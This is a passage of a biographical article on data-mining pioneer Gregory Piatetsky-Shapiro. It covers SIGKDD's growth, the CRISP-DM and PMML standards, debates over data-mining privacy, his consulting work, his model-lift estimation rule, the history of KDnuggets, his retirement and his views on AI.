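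SIGKDD's membership rose from 384 in fiscal 1999 to 1,233 a year later. The ACM made the group permanent on 14 October 2000, as Piatetsky-Shapiro (2000) announced in *SIGKDD is now a permanent regular ACM SIG*. Membership fell from 1,631 in fiscal 2002 to 1,157 in 2003, but Uthurusamy wrote that it passed 1,800 under Kim.

Over 900 people from 34 countries attended the Boston conference in August 2000, then a record, according to Piatetsky-Shapiro's *KDD-2000 highlights* (2000). The next year's meeting in San Francisco drew over 800. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2001) reported in *KDD-2001, Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Conference highlights* that reviewers chose 20 papers and 32 posters from over 200 submissions for that meeting. In 2014, researchers submitted more than 1,000 papers, and the conference accepted 151. The conference has continued every year since, and the 2026 meeting was in Jeju,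 South Korea.

Piatetsky-Shapiro succeeded Kim as chair in 2005 and served until 2009, when Fayyad took over. He inherited an organization with sound finances and an established conference, and his achievements as chair are harder to identify than Kim's. He was also an associate editor of the ACM's research journal on knowledge discovery.

### Standards and awards

When he stood for the board in 2001, Piatetsky-Shapiro promised to promote two industry standards, CRISP-DM and PMML. CRISP-DM (Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining) divides a project into six phases: understanding the business, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. It includes much of the same work as the nine steps he had published with Fayyad and Smyth, but it was meant as a practical guide for companies, whatever their industry or software.

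PMML (Predictive Model Markup Language) is a format for describing a finished model. A decision tree becomes a file that lists each test and the result at the end of each branch. A bank can build the tree in one company's program and use it to score customers in another's, without programming it again. KDnuggets lists Piatetsky-Shapiro as a participant in both PMML and CRISP-DM. A group of companies including DaimlerChrysler, SPSS and NCR developed CRISP-DM, so he was probably more of an adviser and promoter than a main author.

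In August 2000 Piatetsky-Shapiro received the first SIGKDD Service Award, by his own account for starting the KDD conferences and for his contributions to the community, including the KDnuggets newsletter. The first Innovation Award went to Agrawal for research that included association rules. Both men were on SIGKDD's provisional board, but few people in the field had a stronger claim to either award.

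The second award came from the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM), a rival to the KDD conference. In *2007 IEEE ICDM Outstanding Service Award*, Wu (2007) cited the first three workshops, the 1998 conference, SIGKDD, KDnuggets and more than 60 publications. Piatetsky-Shapiro was on ICDM's steering committee at the time. Both awards were for service rather than research, which fairly reflects where his influence was greatest.

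### The dispute over privacy

Privacy had been a topic at the workshops from the start, and in his report on the 1993 meeting, Piatetsky-Shapiro listed it among the field's unsolved problems. His example was a CD-ROM that the software company Lotus had planned in 1990, which he said held data on more than 100 million American households. (The country had fewer than 95 million households, so the figure probably refers to people.) Lotus withdrew the product after intense protest.

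In 1995 *IEEE Expert* published *Knowledge Discovery in Databases vs. Personal Privacy*, a discussion that Piatetsky-Shapiro edited at the request of the magazine's editor-in-chief. He, O'Leary and the other contributors disagreed about how much the new methods added to old concerns about personal records. In his introduction, Piatetsky-Shapiro distinguished three sources of conflict: storing and retrieving personal data, finding patterns in one person's data, and combining patterns about groups. He argued that anyone allowed to look up what a customer bought on a particular day could also work out the customer's habits. Rules that allow looking up purchases but forbid working out habits would therefore be difficult to enforce.

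He illustrated the danger of group patterns with a small medical data set. Suppose that nobody with code A or code B has AIDS, that ten people have some other code, and that there are nine AIDS cases in total. All nine must be among those ten people, so anyone who knows that a particular person has code C can infer a 90% chance that this person has AIDS, even though no published finding was about an individual.

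Daniel O'Leary, of the University of Southern California, started from the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under these, an organization should state why it is collecting personal data and get consent, or have legal authority, before using the data for anything else. O'Leary concluded that knowledge discovery might be off limits in databases whose owners had not named it as a purpose. On a strict reading, a telephone company would need its customers' consent to search their billing records for signs that they might leave. Twelve countries had put all eight of the OECD's principles into law, but the United States did not extend such protection to personal data held by private companies.

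Peter Selfridge of AT&T Bell Laboratories thought such fears were overblown, at least for marketing, because companies mostly looked for patterns in groups of customers. But Willi Klösgen, of the German research centre GMD, pointed out that a finding about a group can harm its members. If an analysis shows that a group has a high risk of illness, a personnel manager may hesitate to hire anyone in it, including healthy people. Klösgen did not think this problem was unique to data mining, since an ordinary statistical table could have the same effect.

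The contributors also discussed technical protections, all of which had drawbacks. Removing names is not enough if someone can recognize a person from other details, such as age, job and district. Analysts can instead combine similar people into groups and discard the individual records. Klösgen's team did this with a German census sample, reducing 800,000 people to about 50,000 weighted combinations of characteristics, but such grouping may hide some interesting patterns. They also generated artificial records that matched the known totals and correlations in tax data. A program can search these records safely, but it can find only what the totals and correlations already contained.

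According to KDnuggets, Piatetsky-Shapiro still considered the problem unsolved at the end of the decade, even with new technical standards such as CPEX, a proposed format for exchanging customer data.

The dispute became much more public in 2003, when the press described Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program, as data mining. The program aimed to detect terrorists by searching linked government and private databases. In February, Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003), in *New Poll*, acknowledged legitimate privacy concerns but opposed a ban on the research. He thought the main danger was gathering all the personal information in one database, and that banning data mining made as much sense as banning addition. In the KDnuggets poll, *Is Data Mining a Threat to Civil Liberties* (2003), 38% of the 124 voters said that many people saw data mining as a threat to civil liberties because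 of the program, and 36% said that only a few privacy advocates did.

The ACM's own US policy committee had warned that the program would probably fail to prevent terrorism and that officials were likely to misuse the data. In July SIGKDD's executive committee, with Kim as chair and Piatetsky-Shapiro as a director, published an open letter defending the technology. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003) announced the letter in *"Data Mining" Is NOT Against Civil Liberties*. Agrawal, who was also on the committee, put more responsibility on researchers. According to KDnuggets (2003), he called privacy a "do-or-die" issue at that year's conference and said developers had to accept responsibility for what they created.

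The comparison with addition was partly right, because banning a general method of analysis would have stopped much harmless work in science and business. But it understated how much analysis can add to the risk. In Piatetsky-Shapiro's own example from 1995, the harm came from combining findings that each seemed harmless, and required no central database of everyone's personal information.

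## Consulting, KDnuggets and retirement, from 1993

Piatetsky-Shapiro started KDD Nuggets, the newsletter that became KDnuggets, because he thought a workshop every two years was not enough to build a community. On 20 July 1993 he e-mailed the first issue to about 50 researchers who had attended that month's workshop. *KDnuggets 10 year anniversary* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2003) correctly places the workshop in Washington. His chapter in the book *Journeys to Data Mining* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2012) mistakenly places it in Anaheim, California, and he repeated the mistake when he retired.

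Piatetsky-Shapiro sent 23 issues of KDD Nuggets in 1994. KDnuggets' *1994 KDD Nuggets Index* lists mostly short notices from readers, such as calls for papers, new data sets and questions. Freitas, who later criticized the rule-interest formula, asked whether any large databases existed for testing discovery programs. Piatetsky-Shapiro summarized press articles, including a January report in *Computerworld* that put the market for data mining at $500 million. The 1 April issue included an item claiming that radar patterns had confirmed the existence of the Loch Ness monster.

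Some of the questions had practical results. Piatetsky-Shapiro told Mayo and colleagues about a reader who, around 1995, was working on a database of payments for foster children in which many names were spelled slightly differently. Another reader saw the question and applied a name-matching algorithm, which helped the payments reach more children.

On 6 May 1994 the newsletter announced a website, Knowledge Discovery Mine, on GTE's server. It was a directory of software, meetings and other resources, which saved Piatetsky-Shapiro from repeatedly answering the same inquiries. He has described it as the world's second website on the subject. The first was probably The Data Mine, which Andy Pryke of the University of Birmingham announced in the same issue. According to KDnuggets, Matheus did most of the work on the GTE site, and Michael Beddows helped run it.

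In February 1997, shortly before he left GTE, Piatetsky-Shapiro moved the directory to kdnuggets.com. By June he was sending the newsletter three or four times a month, and the site had a catalogue of data-mining tools called "Siftware".

### Knowledge Stream Partners and Xchange

In March 1997 Piatetsky-Shapiro joined Knowledge Stream Partners (KSP), a Boston company that developed data-mining software and advised banks and insurers. (The KDD Cup committee list in KDnuggets' *Knowledge Discovery Nuggets 97:19* (1997) gives his employer that June as Geneve Consulting Group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, perhaps the same business under another name.) He started at KSP as a director and later became vice-president and chief scientist. His team predicted which credit customers would leave a large US bank, a problem much like the one CHAMP dealt with, and which borrowers at a Latin American bank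 would default on their mortgages.

KSP had agreed that Piatetsky-Shapiro could spend one day a week on KDnuggets. But the job took more than 40 hours a week, so he often started on the newsletter after ten at night, when his children were in bed. In the second half of 1999, KSP's clients froze new projects while they prepared their software for the year 2000, and KSP cut its employees' hours and pay. With more time and less money, he tried putting advertisements on KDnuggets.

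The clients came back, and in April 2000 KSP was bought by Xchange, a larger Boston company whose software helped companies manage marketing campaigns. *Exchange Application (now Xchange) acquires Knowledge Stream Partners* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2000) reprinted the press release, which valued the deal at about $52 million, all in Xchange shares and options. Of this, $17 million was in escrow to cover possible claims and price adjustments. At Xchange, Piatetsky-Shapiro led a consulting group and then the development of software that adapted offers to customers in real time.

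His own options required 12 months of vesting. By his account, their value fell from $2 million to zero before he or any of his colleagues could sell. Technology shares had peaked only weeks before the sale of KSP.

He left in May 2001, according to his CV. Xchange kept going until February 2003, although he later recalled that it declared bankruptcy a couple of months after he left. KDnuggets' news report *Xchange, former CRM leader, closes doors; auctions assets* (2003) put its staff at 450 two years before it closed. According to Callaghan's *Amdocs Snaps Up Xchange* (2003), the software company Amdocs bought what was left for about $5 million, less than a tenth of what Xchange had paid for KSP.

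### Estimating lift

A bank considering hiring data miners wants to know whether their model will pay for itself, but in the 1990s it could take a couple of months to obtain and clean the data before there was even a first model. *Estimating Campaign Benefits and Modeling Lift* (Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand, 1999) proposed a way to estimate this before a model was built.

In their example, a company has a million customers, and 2% of them would accept an offer. Each acceptance brings in $50, and each offer costs $5 whether or not the customer accepts it. If the company contacts everyone, it earns $1 million from 20,000 acceptances and spends $5 million, so it loses $4 million. (The paper gives the loss as $400,000, an arithmetic slip.) An average offer brings in only $1, so the company has to find a group in which acceptances are more than five times as common as usual. In other words, it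 needs a lift above five. The general condition for a profit is

lift > C / (B × T)

where C is the cost of an offer, B is the benefit of an acceptance and T is the fraction of all customers who would accept.

It is harder to know in advance whether a model can reach that lift. Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand collected results from 26 marketing problems in telecommunications and finance, in which between 1% and 22% of customers were the ones sought. They measured lift on customers whose data had played no part in building the model. For each problem they looked at the top fraction T of the model's ranking, which means the top 2% if 2% of customers would accept. A perfect model would put all the acceptances there and reach a lift of 1/T, or 50, while a random choice would have a lift of 1. The models they examined came close to

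lift = √(1/T)

which is about 7 when T is 2%. On a logarithmic scale, this is exactly halfway between random choice and perfection.

They found a similar pattern further down the ranking. The top fraction P of the list has a lift of about 1/√P, so it contains about √P of all the customers sought. The top 1% contains about 10% of them, and the top quarter contains half. For the company in the example, this gives the following estimates:

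| Customers contacted | Estimated lift | Acceptances | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 10 | 2,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 20,000 (2%) | 7.1 | 2,830 | $141,000 | $100,000 | $41,000 |
| 40,000 (4%) | 5 | 4,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 1,000,000 (100%) | 1 | 20,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | −$4,000,000 |

Profit is highest at 1%, because beyond that point the next customers on the list bring in less than it costs to contact them. The best fraction to contact is (TB/2C)². If an offer cost 40 cents, the formula would give a fraction above 1, so the company should contact everyone and would not need a model to choose.

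The paper described the square-root rule as accurate to within about 20% for a good model. It was that accurate in 19 of the paper's 26 cases. In five of the other seven it overestimated the lift, and in the worst case it predicted a lift of 4 when the actual lift was 2.5. The rule was also derived from those 26 cases, several of which probably came from the same few clients. The claim is hard to refute, too, because it covers only good models, and one can always blame a low lift on the model.

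The profit estimate is even rougher. Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand found that lift usually fell between P<sup>−0.4</sup> and P<sup>−0.6</sup>, with 1/√P in the middle. In the example, the highest possible profit could therefore be anywhere from about $17,000 to $111,000. The estimate is precise enough for deciding whether a project is worth considering, but not for setting its budget.

The rule is probably most useful as a warning when a lift is far too high. The usual cause is what the authors called a leaker, a field that records something that happens at the same time as the predicted behaviour or after it. For example, a model may seem to predict very well who will stop paying a mortgage because the data show who has stopped paying for insurance. But customers often pay for both on the same bill, so the bank would not know about the insurance in time to use it.

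### Independent consulting and teaching

Piatetsky-Shapiro worked for himself from 2001 and, according to his CV, consulted until 2014. The jeweller Tiffany hired him as an expert witness in its lawsuit against eBay over counterfeit jewellery. eBay maintained that it could not check every item, so he looked for suspicious sellers and networks of sellers. For a few weeks one summer he got up before eBay's control team in California and collected data on several thousand items. The next day he compared his predictions with the items the team had withdrawn, and he recalled that they mostly matched. The match does not show that he found every fake, because eBay's staff may have missed some. Tiffany lost the case, though he wrote that eBay later introduced stricter controls on sellers.

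Another client wanted to find early signs of Alzheimer's disease in blood or other samples, using about 20,000 measurements for each person. Piatetsky-Shapiro soon found eight measurements that each separated a few hundred patients perfectly from a similar number of healthy people. One suggested that the healthy people had much more vitamin C, and he and his friends drank extra orange juice for a while. None of the eight worked on a second set of data. With so many people in each group, chance could hardly have produced a perfect separation, even among 20,000 measurements. He concluded that something had probably contaminated the samples from the healthy group.

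His CV, *Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro*, lists work on biomarkers of "a neurological disease" that "found a number of novel diagnostics". If this is the same project, the entry is exaggerated, and his retirement essay is more reliable.

He met the problem of too many measurements and too few people again in gene-expression research. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, but a typical study had only about a hundred samples, so some genes would seem to predict a disease by chance. With Tom Khabaza and Sridhar Ramaswamy, he developed a standard procedure for such data. It combined the predictions of several neural networks to make the result less dependent on any one of them. It also used nested cross-validation, in which the analyst sets some samples aside for testing, makes all the choices with the rest, then repeats the process with other samples set aside.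 This keeps the test samples from influencing which genes the model uses.

Their paper received an honourable mention for best application paper at the 2003 KDD conference. The software company SPSS had planned to offer the procedure as templates for its program Clementine, but the template language was hard to use, and SPSS shelved the project. Piatetsky-Shapiro and P. Tamayo also edited a special issue of SIGKDD's newsletter on microarray data in December 2003.

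He taught at Connecticut College in the fall of 2003 and at Ewha Womans University in Seoul the following spring. He was a research associate professor at the University of Massachusetts Lowell in the same period. He and Gary Parker created a one-semester data mining course, which KDnuggets offered for free.

### KDnuggets as a business

KDnuggets changed its audience before it changed its form. Researchers were the majority of subscribers for the first few years, but by 1999 most came from commercial internet domains. Piatetsky-Shapiro published subscriber figures at various times:

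| Date | E-mail subscribers |
|---|---|
| July 1993 | about 50 |
| End of 1998 | 6,000 |
| October 1999 | about 8,000 |
| End of 2001 | about 11,000 |
| August 2003 | over 11,500 |
| November 2021 | over 70,000 |

He also studied the most frequent words in KDnuggets News from 1996 to 2005. The study appeared in an issue of *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* that Webb (2007) introduced in *Editorial*, and its title gave his conclusion that the field was "moving from University to Business and Analytics". In a later count of the words in the 2010 issues, KDnuggets (2011) ranked "analytics" second, "business" fourth and "research" eighth.

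The shift was real, but these counts are a rough measure of it because he chose what went into the newsletter and had advertisers from 1999. The tenth most common word in 2010 was "sas", the name of a software company that advertised on KDnuggets for almost 20 years.

At first, advertising did not change the site much. It remained a directory of software, data sets, jobs, courses and companies, with a newsletter about every two weeks. Its reader polls were popular, especially the one that asked each year from 2000 to 2019 which data-mining software people used. Python led the 2019 poll. Some of the site's longest-standing advertisers, including SAS, SPSS and RapidMiner, sold the kind of software the poll ranked. Readers chose whether to vote, and a company could improve its result by encouraging its customers to take part, so the polls are better evidence of broad trends than of any one product's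 share.

By 2009 the site's traffic had stalled at around 30,000 visitors a month and was falling. When his term as chair of SIGKDD ended that year, Piatetsky-Shapiro turned his full attention to KDnuggets and began publishing new articles every day. He wrote the publishing system himself, but it worked only on his laptop, so nobody else could help. According to a profile by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research and analytics, the site switched to WordPress in January 2014. He could then take on assistants, starting with Anmol Rajpurohit.

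The timing was good, because interest in "big data" and then data science grew quickly from about 2012. He told Jain in 2015 that KDnuggets had passed 200,000 visitors a month. Matthew Mayo joined in April 2016, and Piatetsky-Shapiro gave him much of the credit for the growth that followed. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Gregory Piatetsky, President, KDnuggets*, he reported a record 900,000 visitors in February 2021. By then the site had more tutorials and opinion pieces for beginners. It had stopped trying to list everything in the field, which had become too large for a directory compiled by hand.

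In 2018 LinkedIn ranked him first among its "Top Voices" in data science and analytics for the KDnuggets articles he posted there. Marketing firms also put him or the site on dozens of lists of "influencers", which mostly measure visibility on social media. An analysis of a survey by Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, is a stronger sign of the site's standing with practitioners. According to KDnuggets, the site came first in it among favourite blogs, podcasts and newsletters.

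### Retirement

Piatetsky-Shapiro announced his retirement in November 2021. KDnuggets was by then part of Padre Media, which also published the website Machine Learning Mastery. He remained president until December 2021, when Mayo was due to take over as editor-in-chief, and planned to stay on as an adviser. This is probably why the site's later interview with him gives 2022 as the year he retired.

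In August 2026 Mayo was still editor-in-chief, and the team had eight other members, most of them writers on technical subjects. The newsletter was weekly, and the site accepted ads only for products and services related to data science, machine learning, AI and analytics.

### Views on AI

Piatetsky-Shapiro told Jain in 2015 that AI would inevitably reach or exceed human level, though he hoped it would not do so for another 20 to 30 years. He pointed out that people who predicted AI would never manage some task had repeatedly been wrong, as they had with chess. KDnuggets (2018) reported over 1,200 votes in a reader poll on when a machine would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. About 43% expected this within 20 years and another 24% in 21 to 50 years, while 12% answered "never". Among respondents in Asia, 60% expected it within 20 years. The voters were readers who chose to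 answer, so the result describes the site's audience better than expert opinion.

KDnuggets also asked its readers when software would automate most expert-level data science. In 2015, 51% expected this within ten years. KDnuggets' *When Will AutoML replace Data Scientists?* (2020) reported that the 636 people who answered the same question in 2020 again mostly expected it in five to ten years, so the expected date had moved about five years later.

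In the interview for the site's 30th anniversary in 2023, his own main worry was that AI would cause unemployment and greater inequality, which could destabilize societies and destroy democracies. He expected people and AI to work better together for a while, but noted that in chess this period had been short. He also feared that AI would soon excel at producing addictive content, since social networks had already shown the danger of optimizing for attention. He suggested some form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and more attention to human creativity as a possible long-term answer to unemployment. He thought this would be hard to achieve and urged readers to learn about the risks, get involved in politics and vote.
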